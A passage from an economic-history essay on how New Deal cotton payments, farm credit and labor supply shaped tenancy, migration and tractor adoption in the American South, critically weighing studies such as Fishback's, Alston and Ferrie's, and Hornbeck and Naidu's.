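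The losses also differed by race, but only for some types of tenant. *The Newest on the New Deal* (Fishback 2018) reports that in cotton counties with more AAA spending, the numbers of Black and white croppers fell by similar amounts, while the number of Black managing share tenants fell more sharply than the number of white ones. Managing share tenants of either race could claim half the rental payment, so landlords had more to gain by demoting them. White tenants may have been better able to resist because they could more easily vote and complain to a local committee, but this is a guess.

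### Retail sales, wages and migration

Landowners received most of the money, so if nobody else had lost income, stores in farm counties should have sold more. Fishback, Horrace and Kantor (2005) looked for such an increase in *Did New Deal Grant Programs Stimulate Local Economies?*, using data on federal grants to every US county from 1933 to 1939. An additional dollar per person of relief and public works spending was associated with 44 cents more in retail sales in 1939. An additional dollar of AAA payments was associated with about 4 cents less, according to Fishback's survey, a difference too small to distinguish statistically from zero.

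The paper concludes that people in farming who owned no land lost a disproportionate amount of income. That fits the arithmetic of the contract, but flat sales do not mean that the county as a whole became poorer. On the 15-acre plot used earlier, replacing a cropper with wage labor moved $73.20 from the family to the landlord. A poor family spends nearly all its income, much of it nearby, whereas a landlord might use the same money to pay off a bank loan. Sales would fall even though total income hadn't changed. The payments also covered wheat, corn and other crops, so the result is an average that includes many farm counties without sharecroppers.

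Statewide income figures avoid the problem of who spends what. The survey reports that an additional dollar of AAA payments raised a state's personal income by at most 15 cents, and in some estimates reduced it. A dollar of relief or public works spending raised income by about a dollar. The AAA dollar was itself income for the farmer who received it, so other people in the state must have lost most of a dollar.

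In a study of state averages from 1923 to 1939, Fishback, Michael Haines and Rhode found that farm wages rose by about 9 percent with a typical level of AAA payments, while the farm population fell by 14 percent. Fishback suggests that the wage increase may reflect a change in who was working for wages. If day laborers who earned 75 cents left farming and more skilled former croppers took over the work at 82 cents, the average wage would rise by 9 percent, even though the laborers had lost their jobs and the croppers earned less than before.

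The evidence on migration is less settled. *Do Federal Programs Affect Internal Migration?* (Fishback, Horrace and Kantor 2001), the first version of a study of all US counties, found that farm payments had negligible effects. The published version, *The Impact of New Deal Expenditures on Mobility During the Great Depression* (Fishback, Horrace and Kantor 2006), concluded that the AAA contributed to net out-migration, but the effect was modest. Fishback's survey reports the effect in standard deviations, which measure how much counties typically differed from one another. A one-standard-deviation increase in AAA payments lowered net migration by 0.14 standard deviations, while the same increase in relief and public works spending raised it by 0.54.

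The published study used average farm size as one of its instruments for AAA payments. Farm size predicts payments well, but it could easily have affected migration directly, because young families had fewer chances to get their own land in counties with large plantations. This problem and the change between versions make the migration result one of the weaker ones.

Fligstein found a much stronger relationship between payments and migration in the cotton counties. In the average county, about 9 more Black residents left than arrived for every 100 living there in 1930, while white departures and arrivals nearly balanced. Larger payments went with more out-migration by both groups, even after accounting for acreage cuts, tractors and the loss of tenants. Fligstein speculates that families expected to lose their places and left first. A simpler explanation is that counties growing more cotton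 received more money, and people had many reasons to leave cotton counties in the 1930s.

Fishback reports that infant mortality was higher among both Black and white families in southern counties with more AAA spending. Since infant deaths were most common among the poor, this is consistent with the poorest families losing income. However, plantation counties were already poor before 1933, so the finding depends on how well the study accounts for that earlier poverty. Malaria deaths, by contrast, appear to have fallen as croppers and laborers left the districts where the disease was common.

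Fishback judges that the AAA probably helped the farmers who received payments and contributed to significant losses of tenants and croppers, with small or negative effects on average income. The studies are not fully independent, because Fishback co-wrote most of them and several use the same county spending data. Still, retail sales, state income and tenancy counts measure different things, and the results for all three are hard to explain if landowners gained and nobody lost.

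### Could landlords take the money without evicting anyone?

Lee Alston's point that landlords could capture the payments by changing the terms of a tenancy is also an objection to these studies. The 15-acre plot shows how this would work. With wage labor, the landlord received $276.00 in 1934 and the family $75.00. Now suppose that the family keeps its plot, but the landlord offers a quarter of the crop instead of half:

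Family: $70.20 from the crop + $3.90 in parity payments = $74.10

Landlord: $210.60 from the crop + $66.30 in AAA payments = $276.90

The landlord does slightly better than with wage labor and still has a family on hand for the picking. He also satisfies the clause about keeping the normal number of tenants, which an eviction might violate. If he prefers to keep the customary half share, he can give the family less land or charge more for food and credit.

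If contracts were this flexible, the payments alone gave landlords little reason to evict, and something else must explain much of the fall in tenancies. In *Time on the Ladder*, Alston and Ferrie (2005) offer two explanations that don't require the AAA. First, pickers are plentiful in a depression, so landlords have less need of tenants to secure the harvest and can rely more on wage labor. Second, a share tenant who had to sell his mule after a bad year became a cropper, regardless of what the government paid his landlord.

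A county's dependence on cotton could explain both its large payments and its loss of tenants. This makes it hard to tell from any comparison between counties whether the payments caused the loss.

The argument is weaker for families the landlord no longer needed once there was less cotton to pick. He could in principle have kept them all on very small plots and poor terms, but he would have had to house them and advance them food until the harvest. Once a family's share was down to the minimum it could live on, he could gain nothing by cutting that share further, but he could save money by dismissing the family.

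Many landlords seem to have done something in between. *Labor for the Picking* cites accounts from Mississippi and Arkansas of "combination cropper-wage families", who worked a small plot for a share and worked for day wages the rest of the time. The Arkansas plantation that allowed each adult 3½ acres of share crop used a version of this arrangement. Such a family could lose much of its income and still count as a tenant family in the census.

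### Farmers' careers in Jefferson County

Unlike county totals, career records can show what happened to individual families. In 1938 a federal survey asked roughly 2,700 farmers in the cotton and corn belts for their work histories. Forms survive for 227 of them in Jefferson County, Arkansas, a plantation area on the Arkansas River. Alston and Ferrie used these forms to follow Black farmers' careers year by year, in some cases back to 1890. In this table, "tenant" means a renter and excludes sharecroppers.

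| Position in one year | Laborer the next year | Cropper | Tenant | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laborer | 83.6% | 12.4% | 2.9% | 1.1% |
| Cropper | 1.4% | 93.7% | 4.5% | 0.4% |
| Tenant | 0.7% | 3.8% | 93.9% | 1.7% |

Over the whole period, croppers were more likely to move up than down. The Depression worsened tenants' prospects more than croppers'. Alston and Ferrie estimate that in each year from 1930 to 1937, a tenant was 17 percentage points more likely to fall to cropper than in the years before 1916. A cropper was about 2 points more likely to fall to laborer and about 2 points less likely to become a tenant.

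Alston and Ferrie cite average net incomes for the district in 1934 of $386 for tenants, $233 for croppers and $226 for wage workers. A tenant who became a cropper could therefore expect to lose about 40 percent of his income, while a cropper who became a wage worker would lose only $7 a year. The survey by Woofter and colleagues found a much wider gap between croppers and wage workers, so Jefferson County may not be typical in this respect.

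The 17-point figure is too high to describe the average tenant. The records contain about 249 yearly observations of tenants in the Depression years, and only 45 cases in all periods of a tenant becoming a cropper. Even if all 45 had happened in the Depression, the rate would have been 18 percent a year, and some clearly happened earlier. The estimate applies to a tenant of about 38, the average age in the sample. Older tenants were less likely to become croppers, and the tenants observed in the 1930s were probably older than 38, since everyone in the survey was still alive and farming in 1938. When Alston and Ferrie also allowed for schooling and inheritance, the effect dropped to 12 points, and the change for croppers was no longer statistically significant. It seems safe to conclude that tenants were hit harder than croppers, but the exact size of the difference seems unreliable.

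This pattern fits Alston's view better than the view that landlords turned many croppers into wage hands. If that had been common in Jefferson County, more of the croppers in these records would probably have become laborers.

However, the survey covered only people who were still farming in 1938. A cropper who lost his place in 1934 and moved to Memphis would not appear in it, so the records would show most croppers keeping their position even if thousands had left. Alston and Ferrie checked the sample against census data for 1900, 1910 and 1920 and found a fairly close match on most characteristics, but data from those years can't show who left after 1933. Croppers made up 48 percent of the sample, compared with 60 percent of the county's farmers in 1930. Croppers leaving could explain the gap, but so could the surveyors' choice of how many farmers of each type to interview.

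The records also cannot separate the effects of the AAA from those of the Depression. Alston and Ferrie treated 1930 to 1937 as one period, which includes three crop years that ended before the act passed. They did not test the effect of payments, and their estimates cover only Black farmers in one county.

### What county figures can and cannot settle

The county figures count against the strongest version of Alston's argument, in which landlords kept all their tenants and took the payments entirely by changing the terms. Larger payments went with larger losses of tenancies, which is inconsistent with that version unless the instrument used by Depew, Fishback and Rhode is badly flawed. A weaker version, in which landlords dismissed some families and cut the incomes of others, fits both the county figures and the career records. It also fits the retail evidence, since families on worse terms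 would have spent less.

Tenancy counts do not show what happened to the people. The count fell by one whether a cropper was evicted or became a wage hand on the same plantation. It did not change when a share tenant became a cropper, because the census counted croppers as tenants. Alston and Ferrie point out that the census also never systematically counted full-time farm laborers, so it is hard to tell how many former tenants stayed on for wages.

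Some tenancies ended because the tenant bought a farm. Fligstein's figures show about 160,000 more white owners and 8,000 more Black owners in the South in 1950 than in 1930. Even if every additional owner had been a tenant, farm purchases would explain at most 38 percent of the fall in white tenants and less than 3 percent of the fall in Black tenants.

Comparisons between counties also miss effects that every county shared. The AAA helped raise the price of cotton everywhere, including on farms that received little or no money. If the higher price gave landlords a bigger reason to replace croppers than the payments did, as the arithmetic of the contract suggests, comparing counties by their payments captures only part of the program's effect on tenants. The estimate of 1.4 to 1.9 percent measures the effect of receiving more money while the program existed, and it cannot be used to infer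 what would have happened in the South without the AAA.

Researchers could answer more of these questions with records that follow the same people before and after 1933, provided the records include those who left farming. In 2018 Fishback reported that he and his co-authors had begun to combine their data on New Deal spending with individual records from the 1930 and 1940 censuses. If researchers can match enough people between the two censuses, they could learn whether a cropper from a county with large payments was still cropping in 1940, working for wages nearby, or living in a city.

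## How credit decided who could buy a tractor

Some cotton counties acquired tractors faster than others, and credit is a likelier reason than acreage payments, which explain little of the difference. A tractor cost several hundred dollars when the average share tenant's family cleared $417 a year, and its owner recovered the money only gradually. Farmers who could borrow on good terms could buy one years before they could have saved enough. In the 1930s the federal farm credit agencies improved those terms, mainly for farmers who already had collateral.

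### The threshold size

Owning a tractor costs roughly the same each year whether it works 50 acres or 200, but the saving on animals, feed and labor grows with every acre. The threshold size is the smallest acreage on which owning a tractor costs less than using animals. Let p be the tractor's price, r the yearly interest rate, L its life in years and s the saving per acre. Each year the owner pays or forgoes interest of p × r, and the tractor loses p / L of its value. The purchase breaks even when the saving on A acres covers both:

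s × A = p(r + 1/L)

**A\* = p(r + 1/L) / s**

Suppose a tractor costs $1,000, lasts ten years and saves $1.50 an acre each year. At 8 percent interest, it costs $180 a year ($80 in interest and $100 in depreciation), so the threshold for breaking even is 120 acres. At 5 percent, it costs $150 a year and the threshold falls to 100 acres. A farmer with 110 acres would lose $15 a year by buying at 8 percent and gain $15 a year by buying at 5 percent.

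This calculation somewhat exaggerates the effect of interest because it includes interest on the full price for all ten years. A farmer who repaid the loan in ten equal annual installments would pay $149 a year at 8 percent and $130 at 5 percent, so the thresholds would be about 99 and 86 acres.

Southern landlords paid between 10 and 16 percent on short-term loans in 1934, which would put the formula's threshold between 133 and 173 acres. At the 37.1 percent that tenants paid on their living advances, it would be 314 acres. The average plantation had 385 acres in crops, so its landlord was above the threshold at any of these rates. A cropper with 15 or 20 acres was below even the 67-acre threshold for an interest-free loan. On these figures, cheaper loans could have brought tractors to medium-sized farms, but a cropper would have needed to share or hire one.

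Better machines could lower the threshold too. At 8 percent interest, the threshold would be 100 acres if a tractor saved $1.80 an acre instead of $1.50, or if it cost $833 instead of $1,000. So more farms could have bought tractors because loans improved or because tractors did, and economic historians still disagree about which mattered more in the 1930s.

Historians also disagree about the farm-size threshold. According to Fishback and colleagues, Whatley tested which size cutoff best predicted the share of farms with tractors, and put it at 260 acres for the cotton South in 1930. Estimates for the Corn Belt, the corn-growing states of the Midwest, are much lower. One historian's two estimates for 1929 are 100 and 65 acres.

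### Why a farm above the threshold might not buy

The formula assumes that a farmer can borrow the full price and repay it over the tractor's whole life. Suppose instead that a dealer requires a third of the $1,000 down and the rest in three yearly payments at 8 percent. On a 150-acre farm, well above the 120-acre threshold, the tractor saves $225 a year. The farmer has to find $333 at once, and then $259 a year for three years, which is $34 a year more than the tractor saves. After that the farmer keeps the full $225 a year. The purchase pays off over ten years, but a farmer with $100 in the bank can't make the down payment.

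Some of the $225 would not be cash, either. A family could use its own land to grow feed for its horses, but it had to pay dollars for a tractor and its fuel. *New Deal Regulation and the Revolution in American Farm Productivity* (Clarke 1991) argues that financial barriers of this kind held back Corn Belt farmers in the 1920s. A fall in crop prices made these barriers worse. To make a $259 payment, a farmer had to sell 324 bushels of corn at 80 cents a bushel, but 863 bushels at 30 cents. A cautious farmer might keep the horses even if they cost more in an average year.

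Lenders also worried about a bad year, so they asked for collateral, property they could take if the borrower stopped paying. A tractor could itself serve as collateral. Olmstead and Rhode mention complaints from the horse trade that local banks accepted tractors as security but refused horses. Manufacturers financed some sales themselves. Tractors lose value quickly, though, so a lender would usually want a down payment or other property as well. A landowner could pledge land, but a cropper had only the coming crop, on which the landlord already held first claim.

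### What the government changed in 1933

The largest federal farm loans were mortgages rather than loans for machinery. In the 1920s, farmers paid about 6 percent on their loans, and lenders other than the federal land banks rarely gave them ten years or more to repay (Clarke 1992, *"Innovation" in U.S. Agriculture*). In the 1930s, the land banks refinanced thousands of farmers at 3.5 to 4 percent over 30 to 40 years. On a $5,000 mortgage, a cut from 6 to 4 percent saved $100 a year, about three-quarters of the yearly installment on a ten-year tractor loan at 5 percent. Refinancing a mortgage could therefore help a farmer buy a tractor.

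The land banks could also lend up to 75 percent of what a farm would be worth in normal times. If a farm normally worth $8,000 would have sold for only $4,000 in 1933, the owner could borrow up to $6,000 against it. At 75 percent of the current price, the limit would have been $3,000. A separate federal fund of more than $800 million made loans beyond the ordinary first mortgage, up to $7,500 per farmer. *A Primer on Farm Mortgage Debt Relief Programs during the 1930s* (Rose 2013) describes these programs and their counterpart for homeowners as the first large-scale mortgage relief in American history. The land banks' share of all farm mortgage debt doubled from one-seventh in 1933 to two-sevenths in 1936.

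By June 1934 the new Production Credit Associations had made 88,388 short-term loans averaging $792.

A third program made it less risky to borrow from any lender. The Commodity Credit Corporation, a federal agency set up in 1933, lent farmers money against crops in storage at a fixed rate per bushel or pound. A farmer could sell the crop and repay the loan if the market price rose above that rate, or hand over the crop and keep the money if the price stayed below it. The loan rate therefore worked as a minimum price. At a minimum of 45 cents a bushel, the farmer with the $259 payment would need at most 576 bushels to cover it.

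Some of the benefit reached farmers who never borrowed from the government. Banks and insurance companies objected to competing with it, but Clarke finds that most responded by cutting their rates and lengthening their loans. Before the Depression, about one farm loan in twelve ran for more than ten years, compared with one mortgage in two after the Second World War. The gains from the credit subsidy were therefore shared out differently from those of the acreage payments. Competition among lenders passed much of the gain on to borrowers, but farmers whom no lender would accept missed out on it.

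### Who had the collateral

Tenants and croppers could not get a land bank mortgage because they owned no land. Production Credit Associations were open in principle to any farmer with adequate security. Farmers without it could apply for emergency crop loans, which were small federal advances. *Federal Seed-Loan Financing and Its Relation to Agricultural Rehabilitation and Land Use* (Wall, 1936) describes these loans in detail.

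| Lender | Security | Number of loans | Average loan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal land banks, outstanding at the start of 1933 | Farmland | 401,000 | $2,785 |
| Production Credit Associations, made by June 1934 | Property the association judged adequate | 88,388 | $792 |
| Emergency crop loans, made in 1934 | Usually the coming crop | 445,000 | $85 |

The third group was the largest, and its loans were too small to buy a tractor. Borrowers could spend the money on seed, fertilizer, feed or tractor fuel, but in 1934 they could borrow at most $250. The Fordson, the cheapest mass-produced tractor of the 1920s, had cost $395 after Henry Ford cut its price.

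In 1934, an applicant for a loan of even $150 had to show that a Production Credit Association had refused to lend the same amount. A tenant also needed the landlord to waive any claim on the crop, so the landlord could block the loan. Applications went first to a committee, usually three leading local businessmen or farmers assisted by the county agent. The committees that heard tenants' complaints about the AAA were much the same.

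Wall estimates that in 1935 close to 200,000 farmers in the ten leading cotton states could get no credit except these emergency loans, although farm incomes had recovered considerably. The main alternative was credit from merchants, whose charges in five southern states in the mid-1920s had ranged from about 18 percent a year in Arkansas to 35 percent in Oklahoma.

The cost of making small loans also helps explain this division, along with prejudice and landlords' power. It takes about as much work to check an application for $85 as one for $792, but a year's interest at 5½ percent is $4.68 on the first and $43.56 on the second. Administering the emergency loans cost 7 to 8 percent of the money lent, before any losses from default, so even a fair lender charging 5½ percent would have lost money on them. Wall concluded that the permanent lending agencies could not take on such borrowers under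 their existing policies. Other federal programs did lend to poor farm families, some of whom used the money to buy land.

Acreage payments probably widened the gap in credit between owners and croppers. They raised the value of the land that earned them, and owners could borrow against the higher value. Clarke describes subsidies working this way after the war, when higher land prices offset part of farmers' growing debts. In the 1930s, the land banks' use of "normal" values would have limited how much more owners could borrow, but croppers still had no land to pledge.

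### The Corn Belt in the 1920s and 1930s

The longest-running debate over credit and tractors is about the Corn Belt, where far more farmers owned their machines than in the cotton South. Clarke compared the cost of tractors and horses and found that nearly twice as many farmers should have bought tractors in the 1920s as did. During the Depression, the share of farmers who owned one rose from 25 to 40 percent. Clarke credits the New Deal with encouraging farmers to invest by making loans cheaper and crop prices more stable. Consistent with this argument, tractor ownership in Illinois and Iowa fell further short of the expected level where farmers had less cash and heavier mortgages.

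Gross (2017), in *Scale versus Scope in the Diffusion of New Technology*, doubts that a lack of money explains why farmers were slow to buy tractors. Around 1930, about 80 percent of midwestern farms had a car but only 25 percent had a tractor, and many farmers had paid cash for their cars. Ford and International Harvester both offered financing for tractors. Farmers in the Dakotas were among the quickest to buy tractors in the 1920s, even though wheat prices had collapsed and many were losing their farms to foreclosure.

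The cars do show that many farmers could find a substantial sum when they wanted something badly enough. The Dakotas are a weaker counterexample, because farmers facing foreclosure must have been able to borrow. Wheat farms were also larger than corn farms, so more of them would have been above the threshold.

Gross's own explanation is that early fixed-wheel tractors were unsuited to corn because they could not cultivate a growing crop. A 1922 study cited by Gross found that they could do 77 percent of the field work for small grains like wheat, but only 38 percent for row crops like corn. A corn farmer who bought one still had to keep four to six horses for the rest of the work, when five or six horses could run the whole farm without a tractor. The saving per acre in the formula was therefore very low, and if the saving is low enough, no interest rate would make the tractor worth buying.

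Fixed-wheel models made up 96 percent of the tractors that the four main manufacturers built from 1917 to 1928, but general-purpose models made up more than 85 percent from 1933 to 1940. Gross used data from about a thousand midwestern counties to test whether tractor ownership followed this change. From 1925 to 1930, for every additional percentage point of farmland in wheat, the share of farms with tractors rose by an additional 0.4 percentage points, while the share of land in corn made no difference. From 1930 to 1940 the pattern reversed, and the reversal remained when Gross controlled for farm size, mortgage debt, AAA payments and federal farm lending. The 1940 census, which recorded the age of tractors, also showed that farms in corn counties were much more likely to have one built after 1935.

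These results strongly suggest that many corn farmers were waiting for a better machine, but they are weaker evidence against credit as an explanation. Gross compared corn counties with wheat counties, so a loan program that helped both equally would not show up in the difference. Controlling for loans also cannot reveal their full effect if struggling farmers borrowed the most. The general-purpose tractor was also on sale by 1925, well before the surge in the Corn Belt. Tractors did not become cheaper in the meantime. Olmstead and Rhode report that manufacturers barely changed their prices between 1929 and 1933, so tractors became more expensive relative to everything else.

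Tractors kept improving, though. Rubber tires arrived in 1932 and within six years were on 95 percent of new tractors. In some uses they increased pulling efficiency by as much as half. According to Fishback and colleagues, White's earlier studies suggest that Clarke had too little evidence on such improvements, which made tractors worth buying on a wider range of farms than Clarke estimated.

Both explanations can be right, because each change adds to the effect of the other. In the earlier example, a cut in interest from 8 to 5 percent lowers the threshold from 120 acres to 100, and so does a rise in the saving to $1.80 an acre. Together they lower it to 83 acres. Farms between 83 and 100 acres would need both changes, so neither one alone explains why they bought.

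### Farms near a lending office

The Production Credit Associations offer a more direct test, because some farmers lived much closer to one than others did. Hutchins (2023), in *The US farm credit system and agricultural development*, used data from 1920 to 1940 to compare counties within 30 kilometers of the association that served them with counties more than 60 kilometers away. The nearer counties had 7 to 14 percent higher crop revenue per acre and 9 percent higher corn yields, but their tractor use was only 1 to 2 percent higher.

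The purpose of the associations' loans could explain the difference between these results. A loan due at harvest suits seed, fertilizer and feed, which bring in money within the year, but is a poor fit for a tractor, which may take five or six years to pay for itself. So the small effect on tractors that Hutchins found does not rule out a larger one from the land banks, whose loans ran for decades.

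Farmers 60 kilometers away could still borrow, so the comparison measures the effect of easier access and probably understates the associations' overall effect. But it could overstate the effect if the associations opened their offices in towns where farming was already improving.

### Loans and payments in 3,018 counties

A 2005 conference draft by Fishback and colleagues compares the effects of farm loans and AAA acreage payments on tractor growth in 3,018 counties across the country. It uses federal records of spending from 1933 onward and census counts of tractors in 1929 and 1939. An additional dollar of farm loans per rural person raised ten-year tractor growth by 0.47 percent. An additional dollar of AAA payments raised it by 0.12 percent, but this effect was not statistically distinguishable from zero. A dollar per person of relief and public works spending raised it by 0.19 percent,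 perhaps because relief jobs kept people in the area who could help with the harvest.

Loans had a large effect. Counties commonly differed by about $76 in loans per person, which at this rate means about 36 percentage points of additional tractor growth over a decade when the share of American farms with tractors rose by only 70 to 90 percent. Loans look even better when public cost is considered, because borrowers were supposed to repay them, while landowners kept the AAA's money.

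However, the evidence for this result depends entirely on the study's instrumental variables being valid. In estimates that don't use them, counties that received more loans did not acquire tractors noticeably faster than others. The researchers' explanation, which is plausible, is that loans went disproportionately to struggling counties, where farmers were buying fewer tractors, and this hid the benefit.

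The main instruments for loans were the latitude and longitude of the county seat. Within each state, counties further north and west tended to get more federal farm money, possibly because officials favored newer farming districts where private credit was scarce. These instruments are valid only if, after allowing for soil, weather, crops and so on, location affected tractor buying only through the loans. That may not hold in Texas, where the flattest cotton land is in the west and tractors would have spread quickly with or without federal loans.

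The instruments were also weak, meaning they shifted lending only slightly. A common rule of thumb is that the F-statistic, a measure of an instrument's strength, should be at least 10. It was 6.93 for loans and fell to 2.71 when the model included farm size and tenancy. For AAA payments it was 12.26.

A small flaw in an instrument can produce a large error when the instrument is weak, meaning that it changes lending only slightly. Suppose that moving west within a state raises loans by $5 per person and tractor numbers by 2 percent. Dividing the second figure by the first gives an estimate of 0.4 percent more tractors for each extra dollar of loans per person. If half of the 2 percent really came from flatter land, the true effect is only 0.2 percent. Had the move raised loans by $50, the same mistake would have changed the estimate by just 0.02 percentage points.

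A dollar of loans and a dollar of AAA payments might have had similar effects. The reported statistics imply 95 percent ranges of roughly 0.13 to 0.81 percent for loans and −0.05 to 0.29 percent for payments. These ranges overlap, so the results don't establish that only loans mattered. When the model included farm size and tenancy, the estimate for loans nearly doubled and the one for payments fell by two-thirds, but that version had the weakest instruments.

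The loan figures combine the Farm Credit Administration's lending with the Farm Security Administration's loans to poor families, so they cannot show whether tractor numbers rose with loans to established owners or with loans to people without collateral. The estimates are also national averages, not results for the cotton South. Among otherwise similar counties, those with more plantation land in 1910 had slightly faster tractor growth in the 1930s. The share of tenants and croppers made almost no difference, so tenancy does not seem to have been much of an obstacle to tractors by then.

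The evidence that credit helped farmers buy tractors is stronger overall than the evidence that acreage payments did, but the size of the effect is very uncertain. Clarke's account of how credit helped is convincing. Hutchins finds a small effect from one kind of loan, and the only large estimate comes from a draft with weak instruments.

### When the tractor changes the farm

The threshold model also treats a farm's acreage as fixed, but many farmers got more land because they had bought a tractor. In a 1916 survey in Illinois, about a third of the owners who found their tractors profitable had enlarged their farms, by an average of 120 acres. In the Dakotas, 44 percent of buyers had added land, an average of 139 acres each. A farmer with 80 acres might reasonably buy a tractor with a threshold of 120 acres and then rent the other 40.

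Olmstead and Rhode used state data from 1920 to 1959 to measure how farm size and tractor ownership affected each other. A 10 percent increase in cropland per farm raised the odds that a farm had a tractor by about 8 percent, and a 10 percent increase in those odds raised cropland per farm by about 2.4 percent. Growth in farm size explained only about 8 percent of the tractor's spread. Falling tractor and fuel costs relative to wages explained another 22 percent, and most of the rest came from changes over time that the model did not measure directly, such as better machines.

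Owners of small farms could also plow for their neighbors. In surveys from 1915 to 1922, 40 percent or more of tractors did some work for hire, and owners with little land were the most likely to offer it. The threshold therefore applied to all the acreage a tractor worked, including land that belonged to neighbors.

The saving per acre also shrank as tractors spread, because horses and their feed became cheaper. After adjusting for inflation, a mature horse in 1925 was worth less than half its 1915 value. Many farmers also bought a tractor for some jobs and kept animals for others. In 1940 about four-fifths of the farms with tractors still had horses or mules. Clarke's finding that nearly twice as many farmers should have bought tractors therefore depends on treating several changing things as fixed.

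These objections make the threshold a weaker predictor of exactly which farms would buy a tractor, but they make credit more important. If a tractor pays best on a larger farm, a buyer may need to borrow for land as well as for the machine, and Olmstead and Rhode expect that large operators could usually borrow on better terms than small ones. A plantation owner often didn't need to borrow for land, because he already owned the additional acres and could work them with the tractor by taking them back from croppers.

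Where farmers had to buy land, many of the sellers were neighbors who had not borrowed to expand. Clarke reports that a quarter of American farms disappeared between 1950 and 1960, yet each year lenders foreclosed on only about 2 farms in every 1,000, while owners voluntarily sold about 30. Land prices were rising, partly because of the subsidies, so owners who could not keep up could leave with some money, but tenants had no land to sell.

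## Labor shortage as a rival explanation

Planters may have bought machines mainly because workers were leaving, in which case wages mattered more than acreage payments or cheap loans. In the earlier example, a tractor saved $1.50 an acre and had a threshold of 120 acres. If $1.00 of that saving is on wages and the rest is on mules and feed, a 30 percent rise in wages increases the saving to $1.80 an acre and lowers the threshold to 100 acres, as the cheaper loan did. If wages rose enough, a farmer would buy the tractor without government help. Where wages are very low, the tractor may not be worth buying even with an easy loan.

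The labor shortage explanation is hard to test because machines also drive workers out. A county with many tractors and few laborers may have lost its workers before or after the tractors arrived. A better test would use a place where workers left first, for some reason unrelated to machines.

### The 1927 Mississippi flood

In 1927 the lower Mississippi broke its levees in 145 places and flooded 26,000 square miles, and many of the Black families who fled never came back. Hornbeck and Naidu used the flood to study how farming changed after workers left. They followed 163 cotton counties in Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi and Tennessee from 1900 to 1970, comparing flooded counties with unflooded ones in the same state that had looked similar before the flood.

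The table converts their estimates into percentages. Each figure is the change since before the flood in a completely flooded county, relative to an unflooded one, after adjusting for terrain, crop suitability, location and distance from the river. Figures in italics are too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

| | 1930 | 1940 | 1970 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black population | −16% | *−10%* | −29% |
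| Total population | *−2%* | *+3%* | *−17%* |
| Value of farm machinery | *−7%* | +46% | +124% |
| Tractors | +60% | +159% | +58% |
| Average farm size | *+4%* | +20% | +106% |

The flooded counties did not run short of people at first, because white newcomers roughly made up for the Black families who left. Hornbeck and Naidu infer that planters lost their cheapest workers and had to pay more for the replacements. That is plausible, but they had no county wage data to confirm it.

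The 159 percent increase in tractors in 1940 amounted to only about four extra tractors per hundred farms. Flooded counties also had more tractors than dry ones in 1925, and without earlier county figures we can't check whether that gap was already growing. The value of farm machinery is better evidence, since it had been changing at similar rates in both groups before the flood. Hornbeck and Naidu also checked counties near other big southern rivers, which had no such flood, and found no comparable loss of Black population or growth in machinery.

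The timing doesn't fit a simple labor-shortage explanation well. In 1930, three years after the flood, the flooded counties had no more machinery than the unflooded ones. They pulled ahead during the 1930s, when the government was also paying landowners and lending to farmers. The delay was partly because the flood had destroyed equipment and planters needed time to reorganize. But New Deal money could also have caused some of the later growth in machinery.

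Hornbeck and Naidu therefore controlled for five kinds of New Deal spending in each county, including AAA payments and loans, and report that their results held. They give no table for this check, so readers cannot see whether the estimates shrank. They also warn that the flood may have influenced the spending, because local politicians who had learned to obtain flood relief could use the same connections to get New Deal money.

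The check makes it unlikely that flooded counties mechanized only because they received more money. Dry counties received payments and loans too, so the check does not show that the money was unimportant. A loan may also have had more effect where workers had left, because a planter there had more use for a tractor.

### Why planters tried to keep their workers

Planters in the flooded counties tried hard to stop people from leaving. They dominated the local authorities that ran the Red Cross refugee camps, and could apply to have "their" labor sent back. In May 1927 the National Guard caught and whipped 21 Black workers who had tried to escape from one camp. The Delta and Pine Land Company, one of the country's largest cotton plantations, set up its own camp and brought its workers there by special train. LeRoy Percy, a leading Delta planter, called the loss of labor "the most serious thing"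 that planters in the flooded area faced.

Hornbeck and Naidu explain this with a simple model of wages. Black workers accepted less than they could earn in the North because moving was expensive and because planters offered some protection from violence by other white people:

**Local wage = northern wage − value of protection − cost of moving**

If a northern job pays $400 a year, a planter's protection is worth $60 a year, and moving costs the equivalent of $90 a year when spread over the years that follow, the planter can keep a worker for $250. The flood reduced the value of protection because abuse in the camps destroyed much of the trust in it. It also reduced the cost of moving, because families who had already lost their homes gave up less by going north. If both amounts fall by half, the planter has to pay $325, which is 30 percent more, as in the tractor example.

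Planters evidently preferred the old method of farming with mules and plenty of poorly paid families, and they turned to machines when it became more expensive. If they had expected machines to make them richer than cheap labor did, land prices should have risen soon after the flood, but Hornbeck and Naidu found no such rise. Delta and Pine Land's profits did not increase either. The company tried tractors in the early 1930s but did not adopt them until the Second World War, partly because it feared public anger over the unemployment they would cause.

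By 1934, however, landlords elsewhere in the cotton South were dismissing tenants. They would hardly have done so if a shortage of workers had still been their main worry.

### Plentiful labor in the 1930s

Most signs suggest that southern farm labor was plentiful in the 1930s. The farm population fell significantly only in Texas and Oklahoma between 1930 and 1940, according to *Cotton in Peace and War*, a study of ten cotton states. Day wages also stayed low. In August 1940 the photographer Marion Post Wolcott recorded that Hopson Plantation, near Clarksdale, Mississippi, was paying day laborers 75 cents to a dollar a day to thin and weed cotton, little or no more than the Arkansas wage Amberson had reported five years earlier. She also wrote, in a caption reproduced in Flashbak's *Life On Mississippi Delta Plantations By Marion Post Walcott*, that day labor was "displacing the old tenants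 on the place".

Cheap day labor may even have helped tractors spread. Faulk (1946), in *Hand-picking cotton*, puts the work on an acre of Mississippi cotton without machines at 73 hours, 50 of them spent picking. With so many people out of work, a planter no longer had to keep tenants all year to be sure of having enough labor for the picking. He could plow with a tractor and hire pickers from town in the fall.

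The labor-shortage explanation therefore fits the 1930s poorly, except perhaps in counties that the flood had changed. Acreage cuts and the Depression explain the loss of tenancies better, and cheaper credit and better machines explain more of the tractor buying. Texas and Oklahoma are harder to interpret because people left farms there in the same decade that tractors spread quickly in that part of the South, and state totals cannot show which came first.

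### Wartime wages and the mechanical picker

From 1940, the war drew people out of the cotton fields faster than machines could replace them. The army drafted young men, and factories hired many of those who remained. The journalist Dylan Matthews, in *Rust and Boll* (2026), gives the average pay for picking 100 pounds of cotton in Mississippi as 57 cents in 1940, $1.10 in 1941 and $2.80 in 1948. Some of that rise was inflation, but *Labor Markets, Regional Diversity, and Cotton Harvest Mechanization* (Heinicke and Grove, 2005) reports that real picking pay more than doubled during the war and stayed high afterward.

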